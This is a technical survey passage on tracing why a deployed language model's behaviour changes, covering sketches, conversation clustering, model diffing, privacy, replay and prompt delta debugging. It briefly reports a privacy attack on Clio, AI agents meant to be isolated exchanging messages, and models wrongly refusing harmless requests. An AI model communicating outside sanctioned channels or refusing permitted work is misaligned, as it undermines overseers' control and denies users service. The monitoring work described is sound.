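Tang and colleagues' MV-Sketch stores actual keys in the table. It looks like a Count-Min sketch, but each cell, called a bucket, holds the total traffic V, one candidate key K and a vote counter C. Requests with key K add to C, and the bucket's other requests subtract from it. When a request would take C below zero, its key replaces K as the candidate.

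For example, suppose a bucket receives requests from accounts A, A, B, A, C, A, A, B, A, in that order. The vote counter goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, and A remains the candidate throughout. Any account with more than half of a bucket's traffic must be the candidate at the end, because the other accounts together have too few requests to cancel all of its votes.

The final values also limit how many requests each account can have sent. The candidate sent at least C and at most (V + C)/2, which is between 3 and 6 in this example (A actually sent 6). Any other account sent at most (V − C)/2, which is 3.

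To handle cancellation, MV-Sketch uses these limits to work out the largest change each candidate could have made, instead of subtracting one table from the other. Suppose account 13 went from 10 requests to 60 while account 6 went from 60 to 10, and they share a bucket that no other account uses. The bucket's total is 70 in both windows, so subtraction shows no change. But the candidate changes from account 6 in the first window to account 13 in the second, and C is 50 in both.

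| Account | Limits, first window | Limits, second window | Largest possible change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0 to 10 | 50 to 60 | 60 | 50 |
| 6 | 50 to 60 | 0 to 10 | 60 | 50 |

Both accounts are found, but both changes are overestimated, so with a threshold of 55 they would be false alarms.

Tang and colleagues measured this trade-off on traffic recorded from an internet backbone link in April 2016. Each minute of traffic had about 29 million packets and a million flows (a flow is all the traffic from one address to another). They set the threshold so that about 80 flows counted as heavy changers. MV-Sketch missed heavy changers only when it had 64 KB of memory, but with 256 KB or less, many of the flows it reported were false alarms. The bit-counter method found almost no heavy changers with 512 KB or less.

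The length of the keys helps explain the gap. A pair of addresses takes 64 bits, so the bit-counter method needs 65 counters per group. If each counter takes 4 bytes, 512 KB holds about 500 groups in each of four rows, and each group contains about 2,000 flows. An MV-Sketch bucket with a 64-bit key and two such counters takes 16 bytes, so the same 512 KB holds about 8,000 buckets per row.

MV-Sketch can also combine tables from several servers. For each bucket, it keeps whichever server's candidate has the highest combined estimate. When Tang and colleagues divided the traffic randomly among six monitoring points, the combined sketch found every heavy changer at every memory size they tested.

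MV-Sketch gives up some useful properties of subtraction, though. Steady traffic no longer cancels out. If the small customer shares a bucket with the customer that sends 400,000 requests a day, the large one will be the candidate on both days, and only the other rows can reveal the small one. MV-Sketch also can't track excess refusals, because it requires non-negative weights and that method subtracts a little for every answered request.

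### Solving for the counts in Hidden Sketch

A bucket in MV-Sketch can hold only one candidate, so buckets that contain no important key are wasted. *Hidden Sketch* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by recording keys and counts separately. A filter of small counters first estimates how often each key has appeared. Only keys that pass a threshold, for example 200 appearances, go on to the main structure.

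The main structure stores pieces of each key. For an internet address such as 192.168.133.1, it marks each of the four numbers in its own small table. It also records the two halves and the whole address in Bloom filters, compact tables that show whether an item has probably been added. To recover the addresses without trying all four billion, the program combines the marked numbers into possible halves and discards those that aren't in the filters. It then combines the remaining halves into whole addresses and checks them the same way.

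Once the keys are known, the program can work out their counts from a Count-Min sketch, because each counter gives the sum of the counts of the keys it contains. Suppose one counter contains only key A and reads 7, another contains A and B and reads 12, and a third contains B and C and reads 9. Then A is 7, so B is 5 and C is 4. A key that the filters let through by mistake gets a count of zero, and the program can remove it. If every remaining counter contains at least two keys with unknown counts, the program solves the remaining equations together. When there are too many keys for the number of counters, the equations have more than one solution, and the program may choose the wrong one.

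Xu and colleagues find heavy changers by recovering the frequent keys in each window and comparing their counts, so opposite changes don't cancel out. They tested this on three internet traffic datasets, using 100 KB to 500 KB of memory. The F1 score, which combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of heavy changers found, was close to its maximum of 1 in every case. The method did better than all five methods they compared it with, which did not include MV-Sketch.

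These tests were fairly small. One of the three sets had only about 9,000 different keys per window. An exact table of these keys, with 4 bytes for each address and 4 for its count, would take 72 KB, less than the smallest amount of memory tested. The main structure used about 20 KB for up to 1,800 keys, or 11 bytes per key. An ordinary table behind the same filter might therefore do about as well.

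### When a short list exists

All of these methods rely on a few keys changing much more than the rest. The theory of sparse recovery, also called compressed sensing, shows how many measurements are enough to find those changes. Let d be the list of changes in all n keys. A linear measurement is a weighted sum of the entries in d, such as one counter in a subtracted sketch. If k keys account for nearly all the change, on the order of k log(n/k) well-chosen linear measurements are enough to recover d approximately.

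The logarithm comes from the number of possible answers. There are about 2¹⁷⁷ ways to choose 10 accounts from a million. A yes-or-no test provides at most one bit of information, so it takes at least 178 such tests to guarantee finding the right ten. A counter can provide more than one bit, but a practical method also has to work when the other keys change slightly. With k = 10 and n = 1,000,000, k log₂(n/k) is 166. The number of counters needed is 166 times a constant that depends on the method, and is still far smaller than a million.

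The standard guarantee for such methods is

Σ |estimated change − true change| ≤ C × (total change outside the k largest),

where C is a constant. If ten accounts made all the changes, the right-hand side is zero and the recovery is exact.

Now suppose that each of the million accounts sends one more request. The total rises by a million, and the ten largest changes make up only ten of that. The right-hand side is then almost a million times C, so an estimate of no change would still satisfy the guarantee. Adding counters of the same kind won't help unless there are nearly as many counters as accounts, because no small group of accounts makes up most of the change.

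The bit-counter method handles this case well. With 2,000 groups, each group's total rises by about 500 requests. If the threshold is 0.1% of the total change, or 1,000 requests, no group reaches it and the analyst gets an empty list. If she lowers the threshold to 400, the groups pass the first test. But within each group, for every binary digit, accounts with a 1 and accounts with a 0 each contribute only about 250 requests. The method rejects the groups because neither count reaches the threshold.

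Real traffic is often somewhere in between. In the service with five million accounts, suppose again that the two customers' counts rose by 9,800 and 4,000 while every other account's changed by 2. With 10,000 groups, the other accounts in a group together contribute at most about 1,000, so the method can recover both customers. But their changes make up only 0.14% of the total change of about 10 million. The analyst should therefore compare the sum of the recovered changes with the total for all keys. Tang and colleagues note that a separate one-pass algorithm can estimate that total.

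A change that affects everyone can also produce a list of accounts that doesn't help find the cause. Suppose a new model makes every answer 20 tokens longer and the operator sketches output tokens by account. At 10 million requests a day, output rises by 200 million tokens a day. The largest customer sends 400,000 of those requests, so it contributes 8 million of the extra tokens and tops the list. But it sends 4% of the traffic and contributes 4% of the rise, so its lift is 1 and it has nothing to do with the cause.

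Whether a short list exists also depends on which key the operator chooses. The longer answers are spread over five million accounts, but if the operator counts by model version, one key accounts for the whole rise. If thousands of accounts ask the same thing in different words, by coincidence or by design, counting by account or exact prompt won't reveal the rise, and the operator has to group the prompts by meaning.

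## Finding prompt classes that nobody has labelled

Counting by exact prompt fails on ordinary language because people can word the same request in so many ways. A sentence with ten places where the writer can choose among three expressions has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, versions, not counting greetings and typing errors.

A fixed list of topics helps only if the change falls within one of them, and texts have no natural units to group them by. In *Beyond One Output* (2026), which looks at how people compare a model's outputs, one participant had asked for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots might differ, but the boy was always named Joe and the dog Fido, and the participant wondered whether that made the stories similar. An investigator should group such stories together when tracing a habit of reusing names, but not when tracing repetitive plots.

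### Clustering conversations by meaning

One solution is to let a program form the groups. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read the conversations. It works in four steps:

1. A language model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out personal details.
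2. A second model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k clusters. It starts with k centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the assignments settle.
4. A language model reads a sample from each cluster, writes a title and summary, and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy.

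The first step removes most differences of wording, so a curt request and a polite one can end up in the same cluster. It also determines what kind of class the system can find. If the question is about the user's task, the system will group prompts by task, and a fault that depends on phrasing will be spread across many clusters.

An analyst can trace a change by treating each cluster as a slice and applying the midpoint split and the lift, with a correction for testing thousands of clusters. Clio's interface already shows how fast each cluster is growing and can colour clusters by refusal rate.

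Anthropic used a similar comparison to look for mistakes by its safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. Claude rated how concerning each conversation was, and analysts looked for clusters where its ratings disagreed with the classifiers. They found that the classifiers were flagging people seeking help with their résumés and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing their characters' combat statistics. Probably nobody would have thought to put the second group on a list of topics to monitor.

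Clio also found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on a single topic. None of these conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but together they revealed a coordinated operation. Tamkin and colleagues say that simple text matching would have missed several of the cases they found.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, drawn from 20 known categories, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, the figure was 84%. Human reviewers who checked the separate steps judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster didn't clearly belong there.

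The 94% has limited relevance to attribution, because the researchers gave Clio the 20 categories and asked it only to match its clusters to them. When Clio created its own categories, it put many questions about geopolitics into a group about explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology. A rise in refusals confined to geopolitics would be diluted in that group. The tests also used one set of conversations at a time, so they don't show how stable the clusters are from one week to the next.

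Cost is a smaller obstacle. The researchers estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at the time, nearly all of it for the summaries. At that price, 10 million conversations would cost about $4,900, so an operator would probably use a sample. A class that makes up 0.5% of traffic would still have about 500 conversations in a sample of 100,000. But Clio can't find very rare behaviour, because it only detects patterns that many conversations share.

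### Clusters that move

If the analyst clusters each window separately, the clusters can change even when the model hasn't. This can happen, for example, when a service receives three kinds of question whose embeddings lie along a line, and the only change from one week to the next is that more people ask about malware.

| Questions | Position | Week 1 | Week 2 | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
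| General programming | 0 | 60 | 60 | 2% |
| Network defence | 5 | 20 | 20 | 18% |
| Malware | 10 | 20 | 80 | 18% |

The analyst asks for two clusters, and the best split minimises the sum of the squared distances from each question to its cluster's centre. In week 1, grouping network defence with malware gives a sum of 250, and grouping it with general programming gives 375. In week 2, the extra malware questions move their cluster's centre towards 10. The first sum rises to 400 and the second stays at 375, so the best split now groups network defence with general programming.

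The refusal rate in the cluster that contains general programming therefore rises from 2% to 6%. The model appears to have become three times as strict with programmers, although it treats every question as before. The same thing can happen without any change in traffic, because k-means can settle on either split in either week, depending on where its centres start.

Real conversations make this worse because they don't fall into well-separated groups. Tamkin and colleagues describe them as a continuous range that k-means divides into neighbourhoods, and warn that several clusters may describe the same behaviour. If a refit splits one class across five clusters, each may be too small for a change in it to pass the significance tests.

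The simplest remedy is to cluster the two windows together, keep the centres fixed, and assign every conversation to the nearest centre. In the example, any fixed split would keep the programming and malware questions in their original clusters, so an increase in malware questions could no longer move the network defence questions from one cluster to the other. The analyst should also repeat the clustering with different starting points and trust only the changes that keep appearing.

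The summaries must also be comparable across the two windows. Anthropic said in 2024 that it planned to keep moving Clio to the latest Claude models. If an upgrade falls between the windows, the new model may summarise the same conversation differently and send it to another cluster, so the analyst should summarise the baseline again with the new model. She should also summarise only the user's prompts, because a summary of the whole conversation may change when the deployed model refuses, which would make a rate effect look like a mix effect.

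In *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, Razeghi (2026) avoids clusters that move between analyses by fixing a list of concepts before looking at the data. Each text can count towards several concepts. Windows are easy to compare because a concept means the same thing in every analysis, but the list won't include a class that nobody anticipated. An operator could use fixed concepts for routine tracking and fresh clusters to find concepts to add.

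### Describing the difference in words

Instead of sorting every conversation, an analyst can ask a language model how two sets of texts differ. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) set out the basic task, which is to find a description that is true of texts in one set more often than in the other. An example is "is military-related". The difference between the two shares is a natural score:

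score = (share of current texts that fit) − (share of baseline texts that fit)

A description can score highly without explaining the change in the model's behaviour. If students are sitting exams this week, "mentions an exam" will be true of more prompts than last week, and the difference can pass a statistical test. But if the model answers nearly all of those prompts, they can't explain a rise in refusals.

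*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) deals with this by giving the language model a goal as well as the texts. In one example, the texts are people's reports of their reactions to two drugs, the goal is to understand side effects, and a good answer is "mentions feelings of paranoia". The model proposes descriptions from half of the texts, and the method checks them on the held-out half. A description must also be relevant to the goal.

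When refusals rise, the analyst can measure how relevant each description is by treating it as a slice and calculating how much of the rise it accounts for. To find where the *model* has changed, she can compare the prompts that only the new version refuses with those that both versions answer.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested a recent version of the method on pairs of models. They gave both models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, a program clustered those differences, and a language model condensed each cluster into one description, such as "Model A uses more tables". They then used 500 new prompts to test the descriptions. Another language model, acting as a judge, decided for each pair of answers whether the description applied and to which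 model. This gives two measures:

- **Frequency** is the share of pairs to which the description applies.
- **Accuracy** is the share of those pairs in which it picks out the right model.

A description can score high on accuracy and low on frequency, or the reverse. For one of the models, which had learned to give risky financial advice, the description "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 pairs. A monitor that tracked only frequency could easily have missed it.

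In a more realistic test, the researchers compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found that the newer one used more tables and mathematical notation, changes that Google had not documented. By counting directly, they confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%.

The method failed on a model trained to assume that its user was a woman. It instead produced the claims that the model gave shorter answers and made up more facts. The second claim held up on new prompts, with an accuracy of 72% and a frequency of 26.5%, but both behaviours were side effects of the training. The method compares outputs, so it can find only what the chosen prompts bring out. Few WildChat prompts gave the model an occasion to reveal its assumption, and it never stated the assumption in the answers the researchers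 collected.

The judge's mistakes also matter, especially for rare classes. Suppose a class makes up 5,000 of a million prompts, and the judge correctly flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags 2% of all other prompts. It then flags 4,500 true cases and 19,900 false ones. If the class doubles to 10,000 prompts the next week, the judge's total rises from 24,400 to 28,800. The increase of 4,400 is close to the true 5,000, because the number of false cases barely changes. But the total grows by only 18%, although the class has doubled. The lift would be far too low for the same reason. An analyst should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand before relying on a ratio.

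### Comparing internal features

The language-model method requires reading and comparing the texts again for every new pair of windows. An alternative is to use a model's internal workings to label each text once with thousands of concepts.

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number in the list rarely corresponds to anything that a person would recognise. A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the list x as a longer list a, in which almost every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

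a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The matrices W and the offsets b are learned in training, and σ turns low values into zeros. Training makes the rebuilt list x̂ as close as possible to x while penalising non-zero entries in a. Because the network can use only a few entries at a time, each tends to stand for one concept, such as dogs. Researchers call these entries features. To name a feature, they show a language model some phrases that activate the feature and some that don't, and ask what the activating phrases have in common.

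Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used an SAE with 65,536 features to compare sets of texts. They used a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, to read every text and recorded which features each text activated. Because the texts could come from any source, the researchers could compare commercial models whose activations they could not access. For each feature, they subtracted its frequency in one set from its frequency in the other, then looked at the largest differences.

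They first tried this on film descriptions from different genres and on answers written in different tones. A language model scored the top features 1 if they matched the known difference, 0.5 if related and 0 if unrelated. The average score was 0.75 for genre and 0.8 for tone. On answers from real models, the SAE found larger differences than two language-model methods, which cost two to eight times as much. The saving was greatest when they compared many models, because they could reuse each text's features. An operator that compares today's data with several baselines would benefit in the same way.

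Kempf and colleagues found a smaller gap in quality. They compared an improved language-model method with an adapted version of the SAE method. The two were about equally accurate, and their descriptions were about equally frequent and interesting. Much of the earlier difference in quality may therefore have come from weaker language-model pipelines. Only the language-model method detected that the model with risky financial advice gave much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. SAE labels are still cheaper, which is a good reason to use an SAE on a large log.

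An SAE can also look for links between prompts and answers, which makes it useful for finding the class of prompts that sets off a habit. Jiang and colleagues measured how strongly a prompt feature i and an answer feature j go together with

NPMI = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / (−log p(i, j)),

where p is the share of examples with the feature or features. The ratio inside the first logarithm is the lift. If 5% of prompts have one feature, 2% of answers have the other, and 1% of examples have both, the lift is 10 and the NPMI is 0.5. The maximum is 1, for features that always occur together.

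They applied this to 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Tulu-3, an open model. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompts were linked with a feature for "hope" in the answers, which contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The language-model method had missed this link. The researchers then wrote new prompts, varying five properties. Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase for multi-part problems involving a character, and sometimes used it for coding questions. Another model built on the same base never used it.

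The usual mistake with an SAE is to trust a feature's name. When the tone of a set of answers became more organised, one of the top features was named "Q/A transition points in educational content". In Kempf and colleagues' tests, a feature behind the harmful advice was described as the use of more connecting words, such as "as" and "or". A log search for connecting words would return almost every prompt. To reduce such errors, Jiang and colleagues rewrote the names of the 200 features with the largest differences and had a language model check the resulting claims against the texts.

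A feature may also be missing. Only 61,521 of the 65,536 features had names, and Jiang and colleagues think this may be because Goodfire, the company that supplied the SAE, removed many features for harmful content. An operator using the same SAE to look for a surge in dangerous requests might miss it.

An operator can also study the changed model directly instead of passing its outputs through a reader. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that learns one set of features for two models. Features found only in the changed model would show what is new. But training favours features that both models share, as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) explains, and the usual way of identifying the unshared features after training can give inconsistent results.

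**Persona vectors** are simpler. To make one for a trait such as flattery, researchers average the model's activations over responses that show the trait, do the same for responses that don't, and subtract:

v = mean(x with the trait) − mean(x without it)

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists monitoring among the uses of these vectors. An operator can measure how far each response's activations point along v, then compare each prompt class's average before and after a change. This takes very little compute per response, but someone has to name the trait first. The vector may also pick up something that tends to accompany the trait. If the flattering responses were longer, for example, v will partly measure length. And if the weights have changed, the old vector may not represent the same trait in the new model, so the operator should check it against fresh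 examples.

### Reports that hide the individual

Many operators don't want analysts to see what individual customers wrote. To protect customers' privacy, Clio instructs the models that write its summaries to omit private details, discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and uses another model to remove any cluster that still looks too revealing. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw texts contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions.

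These safeguards have no mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents an attack on Clio in which an attacker adds conversations designed to make the system's output reveal details from someone else's conversations.

**Differential privacy** does give a guarantee. A randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and for any set E of possible outputs,

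P(M(D) is in E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in E) + δ.

A small ε means the output would have been almost as likely without the record, and δ allows a small chance of exceeding the limit that ε sets. The usual way to achieve this for a count is to add random noise. One conversation can change a count by at most 1, and noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε hides a change of that size.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built Urania at Google, a system that resembles Clio but satisfies this definition. It finds cluster centres with a private version of k-means, adds noise to the cluster sizes, and drops any cluster whose noisy size is too small. It then samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a language model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another language model writes the cluster's description from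 the most frequent keywords, without seeing any conversation.

Liu and colleagues measured what share of the topics in a non-private analysis also appeared in Urania's. The share fell from 72% with the weakest privacy setting they tried to 8% with the strongest, while the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even a slight tightening from the weakest setting cut the share to 46%, though it removed only 11% of the clusters. They suspect that the private clustering drops certain kinds of conversation altogether, but they couldn't tell which, so the missing kinds could include the one an investigator is looking for.

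Small classes have the most to lose. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, use a rule that keeps a newly discovered category only if its noisy count passes

τ = 1 + σ Φ⁻¹(1 − δ),

where σ is now the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) is the number of standard deviations that the noise exceeds with probability δ. With σ at 10 and δ at one in a million, τ is about 49. If the analyst wants ten attributes at two levels of detail and divides the same privacy budget among them, τ rises to about 240. To fill the gaps, SHIP asks a language model to suggest further categories from general knowledge. This can restore a rare but familiar topic, but probably not one that appeared last week.

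SHIP also releases an artificial table that preserves relationships between attributes, which Urania's clusters don't show. An analyst could use the table to see whether refusals rose for one topic on one client. On questions with definite answers about WildChat, SHIP was 12.7 percentage points more accurate on average than the best earlier method.

Large classes can still be found under a strict privacy guarantee. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, used Urania on 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. With a total ε of at most 0.04, they found about 800 clusters, including one of people who wanted pictures of themselves crying with celebrities in convenience stores at night. But the noise ruled out precise comparisons of how people in different categories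 worded their prompts.

Finding one responsible user is harder, because differential privacy limits how often a report can identify any one account as the cause. Suppose the guarantee covers everything a user has sent, with δ at zero. If the report would identify a particular account as the cause at most 1% of the time when that account's data are absent, it can do so at most e^ε × 1% of the time when the data are present, even if the account caused the entire change.

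| ε | e^ε | Highest chance of identifying the responsible account |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.04% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55 | 55% |

This limit applies to anything calculated from the report, so a cleverer analysis can't get around it. An ε low enough to protect an innocent user protects a runaway script equally well.

Urania's guarantee covers one conversation, however, and a user may have many. When δ is zero, the limit for a user with m conversations is e^(mε). If ε is 0.04, a user with a hundred conversations has an effective ε of 4, which is a weak guarantee, and a user with ten thousand has almost no protection. Heavy users therefore get the least protection, and they are the most likely to cause a sudden change. Liu and colleagues leave user-level protection to future work.

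Razeghi provides it by limiting how much each user can add to the totals. Suppose the limit is 20 requests per window. The small customer from the earlier example, who went from 200 requests on Monday to 10,000 on Tuesday, then adds 20 to the total on both days, and the increase disappears. If 500 customers each went from no requests to 20, the total would still rise by 10,000. At an ε of 1, the noise needed to hide any one customer has a standard deviation of only about 28.

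The guarantee applies only to what the system releases, so an operator can use a private report to find the class of prompts and then let a few authorised people look for the accounts in the raw logs. Anthropic makes a similar division with Clio. For safety investigations, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, links the results to individual accounts, and restricts access to a small number of staff.

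## Testing whether a suspected input is the cause

Suppose a search of the logs shows that refusals rose mainly among people on one client version, as in the earlier example, where that version's refusal rate went from 2% to 30%. The argument that the client caused the refusals has five premises:

1. The extra refusals are concentrated in requests from this client version.
2. Nothing else that affects refusals changed at the same time.
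3. The people who use this version ask for the same kinds of things as before.
4. The answer to one request doesn't depend on other requests.
5. The model refuses again when someone sends the same requests through the same client.

The logs can establish the first premise, but each of the others can fail.

Anyone who looks for another change just before an alarm will usually find one. If a company makes ten releases at random times in a week, there is a 79% chance that at least one fell in the 24 hours before any given moment. A new client may also come with a new system prompt or default model, and the log may record only the version number.

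The users may have changed as well. People who install an update on the first day are often heavy users with unusual requests. Once screenshots of a strange answer spread, other people try to get the same answer, so the number of such answers rises even if the system hasn't changed further.

One request can affect another when a server processes both in the same batch, or when one model reads text that another wrote. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages. When requests affect one another, a fault that starts in one slice of traffic can appear in another.

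Resending a request through the new client isn't enough to show whether the client caused the refusals. If the model refuses the request 30% of the time, it will still answer three attempts in a row about a third of the time, so a few good answers don't rule out the client. A refusal doesn't show that the client is the cause either. The model might have refused the same request through the old client, so the analyst has to try both.

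### Replaying old and new inputs

A replay reruns recorded inputs under a chosen configuration, meaning a model version with its system prompt, settings and software. For the service whose refusal rate rose from 3.8% to 6.6%, the analyst samples requests from each window and runs both samples under both configurations.

| | Old configuration | New configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Old inputs | 3.8% | 4.3% |
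| New inputs | 5.6% | 6.6% |

The difference between the rows averages 2.05 points, which is the effect of the new inputs, and the difference between the columns averages 0.75 points, which is the effect of the new configuration. The midpoint formula gave the same figures, but it relied on dividing the questions into two slices, general and security. The replay uses the actual prompts, so it would give the right answer even if the mix of questions had shifted within those slices.

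The logs already contain two of the four figures, but the analyst should replay those two combinations too. If the old inputs don't produce about 3.8% under the old configuration, the replay is missing something, such as users' saved memories or server load.

She should also draw the requests at random rather than replay only this week's refusals. Suppose the model's behaviour hasn't changed, and 1,000 of the refusals were borderline requests that it refuses half the time. If she replays those under the old configuration, about 500 will get an answer, and she could wrongly conclude that the new configuration caused the refusals. About 500 would also get an answer if she ran them again under the new configuration. Anyone who selects requests by their outcome therefore needs to rerun them under both configurations.

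A random sample can include more of one slice than its share of traffic. A plain sample of 10,000 current requests has about 2,000 security questions. The analyst could instead randomly draw 5,000 security questions and 5,000 other requests, then weight the results by 0.2 and 0.8 to get the overall rate. If the requests are independent, this reduces the standard error for security questions from 0.97 to 0.61 percentage points.

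Running the same requests under both configurations further improves precision. Suppose that out of 10,000 new requests, the new configuration refuses 140 that the old one answers, and the old one refuses 40 that the new one answers. The difference is 100 requests, or 1.0 percentage point. Its standard error is about √(140 + 40)/10,000, or 0.13 points, compared with 0.34 for two separate samples of that size. The remaining requests had the same outcome both times, so they add almost no noise.

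Long conversations are harder to replay because the recorded history contains the old model's answers, and the new model may imitate them. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) reports that a model can take on another model's recognisable traits from the conversation history. The analyst can let the new model write its own side of the conversation, but then the user's recorded replies may stop making sense. Replaying an agent that uses tools also requires recorded tool results, because a replay that sent real emails again would do harm.

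### Randomised rollout

A replay can't show how people react to a change. If the new configuration refuses a question and users reword it, the recording won't contain their new prompts. To include these reactions, the operator can randomly assign accounts to the old or new configuration and run both at the same time. A news story or holiday then affects both groups alike, and users don't choose their group. A staged release that starts with one country or with the people who click "update" doesn't produce such comparable groups.

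Sometimes the operator can randomise who is offered a change but not who accepts it. Suppose it offers a new client to a random half of the accounts, and 60% of that half install it. Refusals average 2.6% in the half that got the offer and 2.0% in the other half. The difference of 0.6 percentage points is a fair estimate of the offer's effect, whereas comparing installers with everyone else would mix the client's effect with the difference between eager and reluctant users. Dividing the 0.6 points by the 60% who installed the client gives an effect of 1.0 point among installers, provided that the offer changes refusals only through the client and nobody in the other half can get it.

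If a new client and a new model are ready in the same week, the operator can randomise each one independently. This produces four groups, and comparing them shows the effect of each change alone and of both together. In the earlier example, where only the combination raised refusals, the model would refuse 30% of security questions in the group with both changes and 20% in the other three.

Randomisation doesn't keep the groups from affecting each other. If the new configuration produces longer answers that overload the shared servers, service also gets worse for the group on the old configuration, and the comparison understates the harm. Assigning whole server pools or companies reduces this problem but leaves fewer units to compare. A rollout also exposes real users to the suspected fault, so it makes sense to try a replay first.

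### Searching for the faulty line

A replay may show that the new configuration is responsible without showing which part of it. Programmers use a method called delta debugging to find the responsible part. In *Yesterday, My Program Worked. Today, It Does Not. Why?*, Zeller describes how a program of his stopped working with a new release of the debugging tool GDB, which differed from the previous release in 178,000 lines. His software applied subsets of the changes to the old version, tested each result, and found the one responsible change within a few hours.

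The same search works on a system prompt. Suppose a new version adds eight lines, and line 7 causes refusals. The analyst adds lines 1 to 4 to the old prompt and sees no refusals, then adds lines 5 to 8 instead and sees them. She keeps halving the group that causes refusals and finds line 7 on the fifth test. Doubling the number of lines adds at most two tests.

Plain halving fails when two lines cause the fault only in combination. Line 3 might be an instruction to treat some customers as unverified, and line 6 an instruction to refuse security questions from unverified customers. If the lines are in different halves, neither half produces the fault on its own, so the search can't continue. Zeller solves this by searching each half while keeping the other half in place. The table applies his worked example to the prompt.

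| Test | Lines added | Fault | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | No | |
| 2 | 5–8 | No | The fault needs lines from both halves |
| 3 | 1, 2, 5–8 | No | |
| 4 | 3–8 | Yes | |
| 5 | 3, 5–8 | Yes | Line 3 is necessary |
| 6 | 1–6 | Yes | |
| 7 | 1–5 | No | Line 6 is necessary |

Even if all eight lines had to be present, the search would take 14 tests, whereas trying every combination would take 256.

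Sometimes either of two lines is enough to cause the fault. An ablation that removes one line at a time then misses both, because the remaining line still causes the fault. Delta debugging finds one of them, and Zeller advises removing that line and running the search again. His guarantee of a smallest set also assumes that adding a line never removes the fault. This is often untrue of prompts, because one instruction can cancel another.

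Zeller's tests gave the same result every time, but a language model's answers vary between runs. Suppose the faulty prompt causes refusals 30% of the time on a test question and the old prompt causes them 2% of the time. A single run would miss the fault in 70% of cases, and one miss can send the search into the wrong half. If the analyst runs each version 30 times and calls it faulty when the model refuses at least four times, the chances of missing a fault and of raising a false alarm are each below 1% per test. The seven tests in the table would then take 210 runs, which still takes little compute.

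Delta debugging can also shorten a user's prompt. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* sets out the standard algorithm, which divides the input into parts and tests each part alone, then tests the input with each part removed in turn. If none of these tests reproduces the failure, the algorithm uses smaller parts. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applies delta debugging to the worked examples in prompts.

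*DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) investigates why models refuse harmless requests. Its program deletes sentences and then words from a prompt for as long as the model keeps refusing. From a question about how to "kill" a Python process running in the background, the program isolated the word "kill", and the model answered when the program replaced that word with "terminate". On two collections of wrongly refused prompts, repairs of this kind reduced refusals by 69% on average.

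The replacement is important evidence because the search shows only that the model refuses the fragment by itself, and a model might refuse a bare "kill" more readily than the full question. Changing that one word in the original question tests whether it contributed to the refusal there. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a prompt can have several triggers and that their search returns only one, so the fragment isn't necessarily the root cause. To explain a *rise* in refusals, the analyst also has to check that the old configuration answers the same fragment, since the model may always have refused it.

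### Grok's posts in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people who tag it in posts on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it began posting antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, sometimes without prompting, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

xAI said that the cause was an update to code outside the language model, which went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The update added a set of outdated instructions to Grok's prompt. Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning and ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the lines responsible. They blamed three of the eleven or so added lines. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post, and the third to reply like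 a human and keep things engaging.

xAI said that the new instructions made Grok go along with whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech. If so, the fault was largely an interaction, and the new instructions and the extremist threads would each have done less harm without the other. Grok could also have affected its own later replies, since people could answer its posts and tag it again. xAI switched the bot off on X at about 3:13 p.m. on July 8, citing increased abusive use, so the users had probably changed by then too.

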